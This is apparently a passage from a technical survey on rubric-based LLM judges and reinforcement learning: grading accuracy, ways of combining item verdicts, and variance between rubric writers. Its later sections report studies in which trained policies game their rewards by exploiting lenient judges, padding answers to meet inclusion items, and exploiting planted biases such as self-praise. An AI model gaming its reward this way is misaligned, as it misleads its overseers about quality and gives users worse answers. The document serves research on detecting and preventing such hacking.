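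6. **Compare preferences on the policy's own answers.** Have the training judge score several pairs per prompt with both lists, and count how often the winner changes. Ask a person to grade some of the same pairs with the generated list. If the person also ends up with the wrong winner, the items are at fault. If only the judge does, the problem is in the grading. Look closely at any item that nearly every answer passes or fails. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a classifier could predict judges' verdicts better than chance from the rubric text alone, without seeing the answers. Some items are simply easier to meet than others, but a verdict that hardly depends on the answer is of little use for training.

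7. **Fix the cause and draw a new sample.** If essential omissions cluster in one kind of request, give the rubric writer reference answers or expert rubrics for similar requests, or leave those prompts out of training. Then repeat the audit on rubrics that nobody has checked before, because the old sample can only show that the writer now handles the cases that people have already corrected.

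## Grading each item and combining the verdicts

Even a well-written item leaves the judge something to interpret. One item in the blockchain example requires an answer to contain no unexplained technical terms. Suppose answer B describes "a network of computers that all keep the same list". Some judges would treat "network" as an everyday word, and others as a technical term that B never explains. On the lenient reading, B scores 0.77 and beats answer A's 0.67. On the strict reading, B fails the vocabulary item as well as the word limit, so its score drops to 1.3/3.0 = 0.43 and it loses to A.

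The rubric writer could add that "network" counts as an everyday word, but the same question would come up for "ledger" and "digital". Someone also has to decide whether a comparison counts as an explanation. No rubric can settle all of this in advance, so a lot depends on how the judge grades each item and how the verdicts are combined.

### Measuring judges one item at a time

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, tested how often judges reach the right verdict on a single item. They took 20,685 human-written or human-checked items from six existing benchmarks and had open models answer the 4,273 instructions those items belonged to. Labelling everything by hand would have cost too much, so they used other models to produce trusted verdicts in three steps.

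1. Four judges from different companies graded all the items for an answer in one call. The researchers discarded every item on which the four agreed.
2. The same judges graded each remaining item in a separate call and gave reasons. If they now agreed, their shared verdict became the label. This produced 2,034 "easy" items.
3. For items still in dispute, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the four judges' reasons and gave their own verdicts. If these two agreed, their verdict became the label, which produced 1,452 "hard" items. The researchers discarded the rest.

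Two people then labelled 160 items, and their verdicts matched the models' labels 85% of the time. Differences of a few points between judges therefore mean little. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on items that the answer met and its accuracy on items that the answer failed, so guessing scores 50%.

| Judge | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.2% | not tested |
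| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not tested | 83.0% |
| o3 | not tested | 84.8% |

GPT-4o, which many benchmarks have used as a judge, did little better than guessing on the hard items. The small Qwen model did poorly even on the easy ones, so training projects that use a judge of that size to save money may get unreliable verdicts.

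The test favours o3, because its verdicts helped make the hard labels. It is unfair to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1, which scored 55.7% and 63.1% on the hard items. Both were among the four original judges, and an item could count as "hard" only if those four had disagreed about it. At least one of the four was therefore wrong on each hard item. The benchmark also kept only about 17% of the items the researchers collected. Judges do much better on ordinary items. In a trial with human labels, when all four judges agreed, their verdict was right 96.6% of the time.

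### One item per call or the whole list

The usual argument for grading items separately is that it avoids the halo effect, in which a judge's impression of one quality affects its assessment of the others. For example, a judge that has just approved an answer's warm tone may be more lenient about jargon. A judge with a long list can also overlook an item.

Pan and colleagues compared the two approaches on a sample of easy and hard items, with and without written reasons before the verdict.

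| How the judge graded | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole list, verdicts only | 61.0% | 63.4% |
| Whole list, with reasons | 69.9% | 70.4% |
| One item per call, verdict only | 69.0% | 75.5% |
| One item per call, with reasons | 77.4% | 82.2% |

Separate grading looks far better here, but the way the researchers selected the items exaggerates its advantage. They kept only items on which judges had disagreed when grading the whole list, and the labels for the easy items are the verdicts the judges gave when grading separately. GPT-4.1 was one of those judges, so the 95.7% it scored when it graded the easy items separately and gave reasons partly measures how often it agrees with its own earlier verdicts.

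The gap between separate and whole-list grading is smaller on the hard items, whose labels came from other models. With reasons, GPT-4.1 scored 63.2% when it graded items separately and 59.0% when it graded the whole list, while Qwen scored 62.8% and 57.6%. Pan and colleagues say that separate grading scored higher for every type of instruction in both sets, but in their figures for hard items from system prompts, whole-list grading scored higher. Qwen scored 64.4% with the whole list and 58.3% separately, and GPT-4.1 scored 67.4% and 63.2%. The rules in a system prompt often qualify one another, so a judge may need to see the neighbouring items to understand the one it is grading.

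Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) developed *CheckEval*, a method for grading text with yes/no questions. In a pilot, they found no noticeable difference between asking questions one at a time and asking several at once, so they grouped related questions to save computation. They had not picked out questions that judges found contentious. The result makes sense if separate grading helps mainly with the minority of items that are open to dispute.

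Grading items separately also raises the cost by much less than it raises the number of calls. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had three recent low-priced models give 5,003 verdicts both separately and together. Grading one item per call took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.82 times as much for GPT-5.6 Luna, 1.79 times for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 1.23 times for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Most of the cost comes from the text a judge generates, and the judge generates text for every item either way. With ten items per answer, separate grading cost about two and a half times as much for Gemini.

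### Yes/no verdicts or graded scores

Chen and colleagues call an item atomic if the judge decides "whether" an answer meets a requirement instead of "how much". A yes/no item gives the judge one boundary to interpret, while a scale from 1 to 5 has four, and often nobody has written down what separates a 3 from a 4. But yes/no verdicts discard differences of degree. An answer with one unexplained term, such as "network", and an answer with ten both fail the vocabulary item, so a policy gets no credit for going from ten to one.

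*CheckEval* provides the best-known evidence for yes/no items. Earlier methods had judges rate broad qualities, such as fluency and coherence, on a scale. Lee and colleagues instead had people divide each quality into parts and write questions about them, such as "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" GPT-4o then added more questions and filtered out unsuitable ones. An answer's score was the share of questions that received a "yes".

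Twelve judge models of very different sizes graded summaries and chatbot replies this way, and the average agreement between them rose by 0.45. Their correlation with human ratings improved less, though agreement and correlation are different measures, so the sizes of the gains aren't directly comparable. Averaged over the 12 models, the correlation with human ratings of the summaries was 0.40 for G-Eval, a widely used method based on a scale, and 0.48 for CheckEval. The weakest judges gained the most. Mistral Small went from 0.18 to 0.45, while GPT-4 Turbo went only from 0.51 to 0.52. The pattern is consistent with the idea that sharing a list of questions makes judges more alike without making all of them much more accurate.

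Lee and colleagues say they had people divide up the qualities because a language model given the task often confused one quality with another, such as coherence with fluency.

Newer judges show a similar pattern on graded items. Rao and Callison-Burch used seven sets of answers that people had rated mostly on graded scales. In all seven, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human ratings. For one set of chatbot replies, the average agreement was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and people, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The three language models matched the human rating on those replies 39% to 55% of the time, while a program that gave fixed ratings without reading the replies would have matched it 60% of the time.

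On most of these sets, the language models were also stricter than the human raters, possibly because the humans followed conventions missing from the scales. Strictness applied equally to every answer would not affect GRPO training. The experiment doesn't show that yes/no questions would have done better, because nobody graded the same qualities in both formats.

Describing each level of a scale would make those conventions explicit, but the judge would then have to process the descriptions every time it grades. In an extreme example from *RubriX* (2026), which presents a faster kind of rubric judge, an ordinary judge built on Qwen3-8B can fit at most 20 levels when each description is 1,500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Descriptions of a sentence or two would avoid this problem but leave more for the judge to decide.

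### Code and written reasons

A program is the obvious way to check the word limit, and RLCF used programs for similar items. In *RubricEval*, GPT-4o graded only 68.7% of items that set a numerical limit and 61.3% of items about order correctly, although gpt-oss-120b graded 86.6% and 94.7% correctly. Someone still has to decide, for example, whether the title counts towards the 150 words and whether "peer-to-peer" is one word or three, and the program will apply those decisions rigidly even if they are wrong.

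For the vocabulary item, a program could search for words such as "node" and "hash", but it would have trouble telling whether the answer had explained them. A model can recognise an explanation. If it also gives a reason, such as "fails because 'network' is never defined", instead of only a "no", a developer can see how it read the item and then correct it.

Asking a judge to give reasons raised accuracy by 7 to 9 points in the comparison by Pan and colleagues, who suggest that writing reasons forces the judge to find evidence for its verdict. But the extra text is expensive. Generated text made up 56% to 79% of the cost in the runs by Rao and Callison-Burch that graded items separately.

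Their paper also shows that a judge can do well without writing anything. It tests two "decision models", classifiers that return only a probability for each permitted verdict. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much, yet each decision model was significantly less accurate than they were in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. This held whether the language models graded items one at a time or together. But a developer who wants to know how the judge understood "technical terms" would learn little from a probability of 0.8.

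### Weights, vetoes and all-or-nothing rewards

The rule for combining the judge's verdicts can determine which answer wins. The table shows the results of applying several rules to the two blockchain answers. In every case, the judge treats "network" as an everyday word. If an answer fails a veto item, its whole score is set to zero.

| Rule | Answer A (jargon, 140 words) | Answer B (plain, 165 words) | Winner |
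|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum: technical terms 1.0, length 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.77 | B |
| Weighted sum: technical terms 0.7, length 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.67 | A |
| Weighted sum with a veto on technical terms | 0 | 0.77 | B |
| Weighted sum with a veto on length | 0.67 | 0 | A |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | neither |

The user never said whether the word limit mattered more than plain language. Whoever sets each item's weight decides this for the user, so the weights are as much a part of how the instructions are interpreted as the wording of the items.

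A weighted sum gives partial credit, which helps a policy that can't yet meet every requirement, but it also means minor merits can make up for a serious fault. In the rubric for the sodium bicarbonate question, which Gunjal and colleagues print in full, two items are essential, three important and one optional, apart from a pitfall item. With their training weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, the six items total 4.4. An answer that fails only the item on the dose scores 3.4/4.4 = 0.77. An answer with the right dose that misses two important items and the optional one scores 2.7/4.4 = 0.61. The answer with the wrong dose therefore scores higher, even though the prompt for the rubric writer describes an answer that lacks an essential item as "invalid".

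The pitfall item could also make the score wrong. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls positively, as in "avoids misinformation", so an answer gains 0.9 for meeting one. But the pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric begins "Does not mention the risks" of correcting the acidosis too fast. If the judge received that wording unchanged and applied it literally, it would reward an answer for leaving out the warning. This might help explain why removing the pitfall items made no difference to their results.

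All-or-nothing scoring rules out such trade-offs, but it may give the policy nothing to learn from. If all the answers in a GRPO group score 0, none gets a positive advantage. Suppose a policy meets each item 80% of the time, independently of the others. With four items, 41% of its answers would earn the reward, but with 20 items only about 1% would. About five in six groups of 16 answers would then contain no success. The judge's mistakes also add up. If it wrongly fails 5% of the items that an answer meets, a perfect answer would earn the reward 81% of the time with four items but only 36% of the time with 20.

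In experiments with Meta's RIFL method, the policy scored 58.1 on AdvancedIF when trained with an all-or-nothing reward and 53.6 when rewarded for the share of items met. He, Li and colleagues suggest that the share may be a noisier reward because the judge makes mistakes on individual items. This is doubtful, since one wrong verdict out of ten changes the share by 0.1 but can turn an all-or-nothing reward from 1 to 0. They suggest more convincingly that the all-or-nothing reward did better because it matches AdvancedIF's own scoring, which gives credit only when an answer meets every item.

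The ranking also varied with the kind of conversation. On instructions carried over from earlier turns, rewarding the share of items led to a score of 64.4, compared with 56.4 for all-or-nothing. On complex single messages, it led to 49.8, below both the 66.4 for all-or-nothing and the untrained model's 60.7. He, Li and colleagues also tried an equal mix of the two rewards and report an average score of 55.7, between the other two. But the three scores behind that figure average 52.8, which would put the mix last. Either the reported average or one of the scores must be wrong, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a compromise helps.

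Veto items limit strict grading to requirements that nobody should trade away, such as a safe dose. They suit requirements that the rubric writer is sure of and the judge can check reliably. The vocabulary item would make a poor veto, because a judge's view of one word could erase credit for everything else.

### Giving the judge the whole rubric for one score

Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of using the same kind of rubric. In the explicit version, the judge checked each item separately and the formula combined the verdicts. In the implicit version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. The implicit version performed best overall. The researchers say fixed weights are easier to interpret but can be brittle, and they leave the choice to the developer.

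The implicit version, which doesn't grade items separately, did no worse, and this weakens the claim that separate grading is what fixes how instructions are read. Apart from the rubric, its judge prompt is almost the same as the prompt for a plain overall mark, yet adding the rubric raised the score on the clinical conversations by 12 points. Most of the benefit must have come from telling the judge what to look for.

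The judge still had plenty of discretion because its prompt told it to consider the items "holistically". It could treat a 165-word answer as a near miss, or mark down a wrong dose more heavily than a formula would. It also didn't seem to need the writer's view of which items mattered most. When Gunjal and colleagues removed labels such as "essential" and "optional", the score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%, which may be chance but gives no sign that the labels helped. Under this method, a rubric can settle what the judge looks for while leaving it to set the priorities, which decide the winner in the blockchain example.

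The comparison changed both whether the judge graded items separately and whether a formula or the judge combined the results, so it doesn't isolate the effect of separate grading. Testing a third version, in which the judge gives all its verdicts in one call and a formula combines them, would show which change mattered. The researchers also chose the weights themselves, and other weights might have worked better.

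The choice of judge still mattered when judges shared a rubric. In a further experiment on medical questions, scores ranged from 25.0% to 27.9% across four judges with rubrics, and from 22.0% to 25.4% without. The range shrank only from 3.4 points to 2.9, though Gunjal and colleagues describe the rubric scores as more tightly clustered. Scores with the smallest judge rose most, from 22.0% to 26.7%, while those with a judge twice its size barely rose. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) likewise reports that checklists don't always improve a judge's evaluations.

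A single mark also makes the judge harder to check. If answer B gets 6 out of 10, nobody can tell whether it lost marks for its length or for the word "network".

### Crossing rubric writers with judges

Developers can find out whether disagreement comes from the judges or the rubrics by varying one at a time. They need about 100 pairs of answers, two rubric writers (people, or models from different families) and two judges. Each writer produces a rubric for every instruction without seeing the other's. Each judge then picks the better answer in every pair, once without a rubric and once with each writer's rubric. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

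| Comparison | Pairs with the same winner, out of 100 (invented) |
|---|---|
| Two judges, no rubric | 75 |
| The same two judges, one shared rubric | 92 |
| One judge, rubrics from two writers | 70 |

The shared rubric cuts the disagreements between the judges from 25 to 8 because the judges now follow one writer's interpretation of the instructions. The other writer interpreted them differently, and when the same judge switches to that writer's rubric, the winner changes in 30 pairs. The choice of writer therefore affects the outcome more than the choice of judge did before there was a rubric.

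A project with a single rubric writer has no way to find the figure of 70, because it has only one rubric for each instruction and every comparison holds the writer's reading constant. It can still add judges, repeat the grading and accurately report that agreement rose from 75 to 92. Most published evidence on agreement also holds the rubric constant. The 12 judges in *CheckEval* answered the same questions. Pan and colleagues had three judges grade one model's answers against the same items, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores narrowed from 25 points to 12 when the judges graded items separately and gave reasons. Neither result shows what would have happened with items written by someone else.

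Some of the 30 changes could be noise, so each judge should also grade the pairs twice with the same rubric. If a judge gives the same verdict both times on 96 pairs, noise accounts for only a small part of the difference. With 100 pairs, a figure of 70 has a margin of error of about 9 points, which is precise enough to distinguish it from 92.

The test is cheap compared with a training run. With 7.5 items per rubric, two rubrics and two judges, grading 200 answers item by item takes 6,000 verdicts. At the prices Rao and Callison-Burch paid, the verdicts would cost roughly $13 with Luna and Gemini as the judges. Writing the second set of rubrics would add to that.

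The pairs to examine by hand are those whose winner changes between the two writers' lists. If the lists contain different items, one writer has probably seen a requirement that the other missed or invented one that the user didn't have. If the items match and only the weights differ, as with length and technical terms, the writers disagree about priorities. A better judge can't resolve either case, so the developer has to ask the person who gave the instruction, who may never have considered which requirement matters more.

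## What optimisation does to a fixed rubric

The audits and comparisons in the last two sections use answers collected in advance. During training, a policy keeps changing its answers to score higher, so a grading mistake that is rare in an audit can become common. Suppose the judge in the blockchain example passes the item on unexplained technical terms whenever an answer includes a friendly comparison, even if "hash" and "node" go unexplained. If one answer in ten includes a comparison, the mistake affects few scores at first. But GRPO makes those answers more likely with every update, and after a few hundred, most answers may contain a comparison and plenty of unexplained jargon.

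A gap in the rubric can do similar damage even if the judge reads every item correctly. If no item penalises false statements, adding material can raise the policy's score but never lower it, even when the material is false. In a May 2026 study, researchers at Scale AI separated judging errors from gaps in the rubric.

### Training against a weak judge and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large machine-written collection. For each subject, they trained the model once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the more accurate and more expensive gpt-oss-120b, and kept the other settings the same.

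Every 25 training steps, a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts per subject. The panel's verdicts never affected the reward. The training judge and the panel used the same rubrics and formula, so any gap between their scores must come from how they applied the rubric items.

To track this gap, the researchers looked only at newly credited items, which the training judge had failed at the previous check and now passed:

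exploitation rate = weight of newly credited items that all three panel judges reject ÷ weight of all newly credited items

Suppose an answer to the blockchain request first gets credit only for being correct. At the next check, the training judge also passes the items on technical terms (weight 1.0), length (0.7) and warm tone (0.3). All three panel judges reject the item on technical terms, but only two reject the one on tone, so only the item on technical terms counts as wrongly credited. The exploitation rate is its weight divided by the total weight of the newly credited items, or 1.0/2.0 = 0.50. The item on correctness is left out because the policy already had credit for it.

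| | GPT-4o-mini (weak) | gpt-oss-120b (strong) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medical | rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The policy improved under the weak judge only at first. In the medical run, its score from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's score kept rising. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this drop as a quarter of the earlier gain, but their figures give about a fifth. With the strong judge, the policy reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that score.

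The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy isn't getting better at misleading the judge. As training continues, fewer real improvements are left, so items that the weak judge passes by mistake form a larger share of the new credits. The fall on HealthBench is therefore better evidence than the exploitation rate that the answers got worse. Using a larger policy didn't prevent the problem. When the researchers repeated the medical run with the weak judge on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

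The rates for the strong judge are harder to interpret. On answers that medical and science experts had graded, the panel members' F1 scores ranged from 79 to 81 out of 100, and gpt-oss-120b scored 80. When the panel overrules the strong judge, an expert might agree with either. Mahmoud and colleagues treat their exploitation rates as lower bounds because an item counts only if all three panel judges reject it, but all three could make the same mistake.

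### Three kinds of lenient verdict

The researchers collected 53,447 wrongly credited items from the four runs. GPT-5.4 explained each error in one sentence without mentioning the subject, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into types. The table gives an invented example of each of the three main types for the blockchain request.

| Type of error | Share | Item | What the judge accepts |
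|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | "Explains what a block is and how blocks are linked" | A description of a block |
| Implied content treated as stated | 34.6% | "States that no single company controls the record" | "Everyone keeps a copy" |
| Loose match | 29.4% | "Explains that changing one block invalidates later ones" | "Blockchain is very secure" |

The real errors are similar. In one case, an item required at least three distinct things, each with an explanation, but the judge accepted several examples. In another, the judge passed a recommendation that lacked the required reason.

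The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly identical and hardly changed during training. The policy learned a looser version of each requirement than its wording called for. The written rubric didn't prevent this interpretive drift at the level of a single item. The exploitation rate counts only undeserved credit, so it doesn't measure how often the judges were too strict.

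A rubric writer can avoid some of the compound errors by keeping to one requirement per item, as RLCF tried to do. The grading prompt here already included an instruction to fail an item unless the answer met every part of it, but that wasn't enough to prevent these errors.

### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Because a panel of frontier models is expensive, Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needs no second judge. At each check, they put the rubric in the policy's system prompt and had it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then measured how likely the policy was to write those same answers with and without the rubric in front of it. They call the difference the self-internalisation gap:

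gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

A log-probability is 0 for a token certain to come next, and more negative for less likely tokens. If the average log-probability is −0.90 without the rubric and −0.70 with it, the gap is −0.20. If the averages are later −0.75 and −0.70, the gap has shrunk to −0.05, and the policy's ordinary answers have become much more like those it writes with the rubric.

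The gap tracked the panel's score closely in all four runs, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking around the middle of training, within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The weak judge's own score was highest at or near the end, so it didn't indicate when the panel's score had peaked. In the medical runs with three sizes of policy, choosing the checkpoint with the smallest gap lowered the panel's score by at most 0.13 points out of 100, compared with the best checkpoint. Choosing the checkpoint that the weak judge scored highest lowered it by between 0.45 and 1.81 points, so choosing by the gap worked, but the benefit was small.

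Before any training, the panel scored the policy's answers to medical questions at 0.75 when the policy could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. Training with the weak judge never raised the second score above 0.38. The policy could already meet most of the requirements and mainly lacked information about which ones the judge would check.

A shrinking gap shows only that the policy is learning to follow the rubric, which is not reassuring if the rubric is bad. The gap kept shrinking in the medical run with the strong judge, even though that run produced the clearest conflict between the rubric and overall quality.

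### A sound judge and an incomplete rubric

For that run, the panel compared the final policy's answers with the original model's. Its three judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they did not. They also rated answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall.

| Quality | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
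| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The judges without the rubric weren't neutral. Their prompt included descriptions of the five qualities and an instruction to pay special attention to factual correctness. It also included an instruction to score a response with many points, several of them wrong, below a shorter one that is fully accurate. This nearly describes the difference between the trained policy and the original. The instruction may be sensible, but nobody asked potential users of these answers whether they agreed with it.

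The size of the reversal also depended on the questions. On HealthBench questions, the trained policy's overall rating was only 0.24 points below the original's. Training with the strong judge on science questions also led to a smaller loss, but the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons without a rubric.

#### What the rubrics rewarded

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 items from 500 of the rubrics. Items that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and more than half of that was for making specific factual statements. Items that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion items that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault items it avoided fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest single rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety disclaimers, which are easy to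 add to almost any medical answer.

The exact split depends on how one classifies each item. The researchers' example of an inclusion item about style is "clear, jargon-free language", which could also count as a ban on jargon. But style items carry 11.3% of the weight, so reclassifying them would still leave inclusion far ahead.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a 16-item RubricHub rubric for a question about the typical age range of children with nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation common in small children. One item requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", another a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and a third a separate section called "Upper Age Limit". Two others require a brief, focused answer. If all the items had equal weight, a long answer that failed only those two would score 14/16, or 0.88. The answer "usually 1 to 4 years,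 most often 2 to 3" is probably what the user wanted, but it would meet about four items and score about 0.25.

The policy responded to rewards like these by writing longer answers. On the 500 medical prompts, the average length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of false claims also rose. The proportion of false claims may not have increased. Across checkpoints, meeting more inclusion items was correlated with more claims (0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but not with the share of claims that were false (−0.01). A user who acts on every statement is still worse off with ten errors than with three, even if the number of correct statements grows in proportion.

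#### Why faults are harder to list

A rubric writer can list the main facts that an explanation of blockchain should contain, but not every mistake it could make. An answer could claim that a bank runs the network, that nobody can ever steal bitcoin or that every blockchain is anonymous, and the writer would need to foresee each claim to write an item against it. Developers can ban a fault after seeing it, as RLCF's researchers did when they added a universal item to stop overviews, but a policy can still go wrong in many other ways.

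A general item such as "contains no false statements" covers every false statement but is much harder to judge. The judge can credit a required fact after finding one matching sentence, but to pass the general item it must check every sentence against facts the item doesn't supply. If the general item has the same weight as a single fact, failing it also lowers the score only slightly. For example, in a rubric of 26 equally weighted items, an answer that gains four facts but fails the item on false statements still has a net gain of 3/26, or about 0.12.

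### Missing items or a bad way of adding them

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) offers a different explanation for the reversal. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench. Its score on HealthBench's rubrics for individual questions rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of items that doctors had written to assess whether a response makes the right decision for the user. Three training runs gave the same pattern.

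In one test, the user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' items, one of which is that advice to seek care should not be buried in verbose text.

The researchers blame the weighted sum, which lets several reminders to drink water make up for leaving out the advice to call an ambulance. Before training, they edited the model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as paraphrasing the answer changed it.

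They then grouped related items without changing their wording, and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every item in it. This recovered about a third of the loss on the doctors' items. Asking the judge to score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%. Making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost none, so length alone doesn't explain the loss.

These are good reasons to think that adding up the items caused part of the problem, but most of the loss remained in both experiments. The researchers' full method also gives each group a condition that cancels that group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8 on the doctors' items, still far below the original model's 54.1. The missing penalties that Mahmoud and colleagues identified could explain some of the remaining loss.

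The reversal did not occur in every domain either. Two judges without rubrics preferred the trained policy almost every time in creative writing, where extra material is probably less harmful than in advice about a sick baby. They also preferred it in general dialogue. In science they disagreed, with one preferring the trained policy in nearly every pair and the other preferring the original in 90%.

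### How far the Scale AI results reach

Mahmoud and colleagues trained only small and medium-sized policies, and they trained the larger two only on medical questions with the weak judge. They ran each setting once, so they can't say how much the curves would vary between runs. Language models supplied all the reference verdicts during training, and none of the data tested whether a policy follows detailed user instructions.

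Every judge in the study also graded the whole rubric in a single call. Pan and colleagues found that judges did better on disputed items when they graded each item separately, so separate grading might have prevented some of the wrong credits. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the two approaches on medical answers that experts had graded, and agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 points. But those answers came from GPT-4 models that hadn't been trained against the judge, so the study doesn't test whether separate grading would reduce exploitation during training.

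The choice of rubrics may matter just as much. The medical policies in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* and *Rubric Dropout* also learned from RubricHub, so the three studies are not independent evidence about rubrics in general. RubricHub's medical rubrics average about 30 items, compared with 7.5 in the work by Gunjal and colleagues. A short rubric gives a policy less incentive to write 6,000 characters, but none of the three studies trained a medical policy on short rubrics. The science policy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* learned from Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics, and the two judges that graded without rubrics disagreed about whether training had improved it.

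### The proof that no finite list suits every goal

Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no fixed rubric can be long enough to leave nothing out, and describe this as a limit that better rubric design cannot overcome. The proof comes from *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024), which proposed generating new grading criteria for each request. The theorem is that, for any finite set of rubric items, some possible "true reward" has zero correlation with every weighted sum of those items.

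Suppose a rubric has one item, which checks for a warm tone. Half the answers are warm, and plain language is equally common among the warm and the cold ones. For a user who cares only about plain language, the rubric's scores are no better a guide to quality than giving every answer the same score. Adding an item on plain language solves the problem for this user, but another user might care only about some third property. This can continue as long as answers vary in more ways than the items can express.

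The theorem therefore rules out a list that works for every conceivable goal, but it doesn't show that a list fails for any goal people actually have, because the proof uses a "true reward" constructed after the items are fixed, specifically to defeat them. For example, a rubric for medical advice can be sound even if it would be useless to someone who judges answers by their number of vowels.

The theorem is also limited to weighted sums. A user might want either a comparison or a worked example, but not both. If each feature appears in half of the answers, independently of the other, no weighted sum of the two rubric items correlates with what the user wants. A rule that accepts only answers containing exactly one of the two features would identify the right answers every time.

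The theorem is also not a reason to write new items for each request, though Gupta and colleagues use it to motivate that approach. A system that writes a new rubric for every prompt still gives each answer one final score. If we treat that score as a single item, the theorem again provides a true reward that is uncorrelated with it. The same argument applies to a reward model or a human grader. The case for prompt-specific rubrics must rest on experiments, such as the comparison with four generic items by Gunjal and colleagues.

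The theorem does not establish how likely different rewards are, so Chen and colleagues go further than the proof when they write that the probability of a fixed rubric matching the true reward approaches zero as tasks become more varied. Gupta and colleagues say that their results do not refute the performance of fixed criteria in complex real-world settings.

### Planting a bias to see when hacking begins

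In ordinary training runs, nobody knows exactly when a policy started to exploit its judge or which weakness it found first. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this in June by planting the weakness themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses the reward:

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the planted feature, 0 if not)

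The planted feature was a particular set of words, a fixed format, a phrase of blessing, or praise for the answer itself. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each of these on both medical questions and instruction-following tasks. They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which two signals had both crossed their thresholds: the gap between the full reward and the ordinary judge's score, and the share of high-scoring answers with the planted feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result.

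Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. For each one, the researchers also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before hacking began. A value of 1 means the feature was equally common in good and bad answers, and a lower value means it was more common in bad ones.

| Planted feature | Training task | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases of blessing | Medical | 1.02 | 68 |
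| Particular words | Medical | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Fixed format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

The policy found a weakness sooner when the feature involved already appeared in good answers, perhaps because ordinary training rewarded both together. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but if the pattern holds, the first weaknesses a policy finds may also be hard to notice because they look like part of a good answer. The friendly comparison in the blockchain example would be one such weakness.

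Self-praise took longest to appear but did the most damage. Medical training raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without a planted bias, but lowered it to 36.1 with a bonus for self-praise. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, instruction training raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3 without the bias and lowered it to 23.7 with the bonus. The instruction-trained policy that received the bonus still scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, slightly above its starting point of 10.3, so a developer relying on that benchmark alone would have missed the problem.

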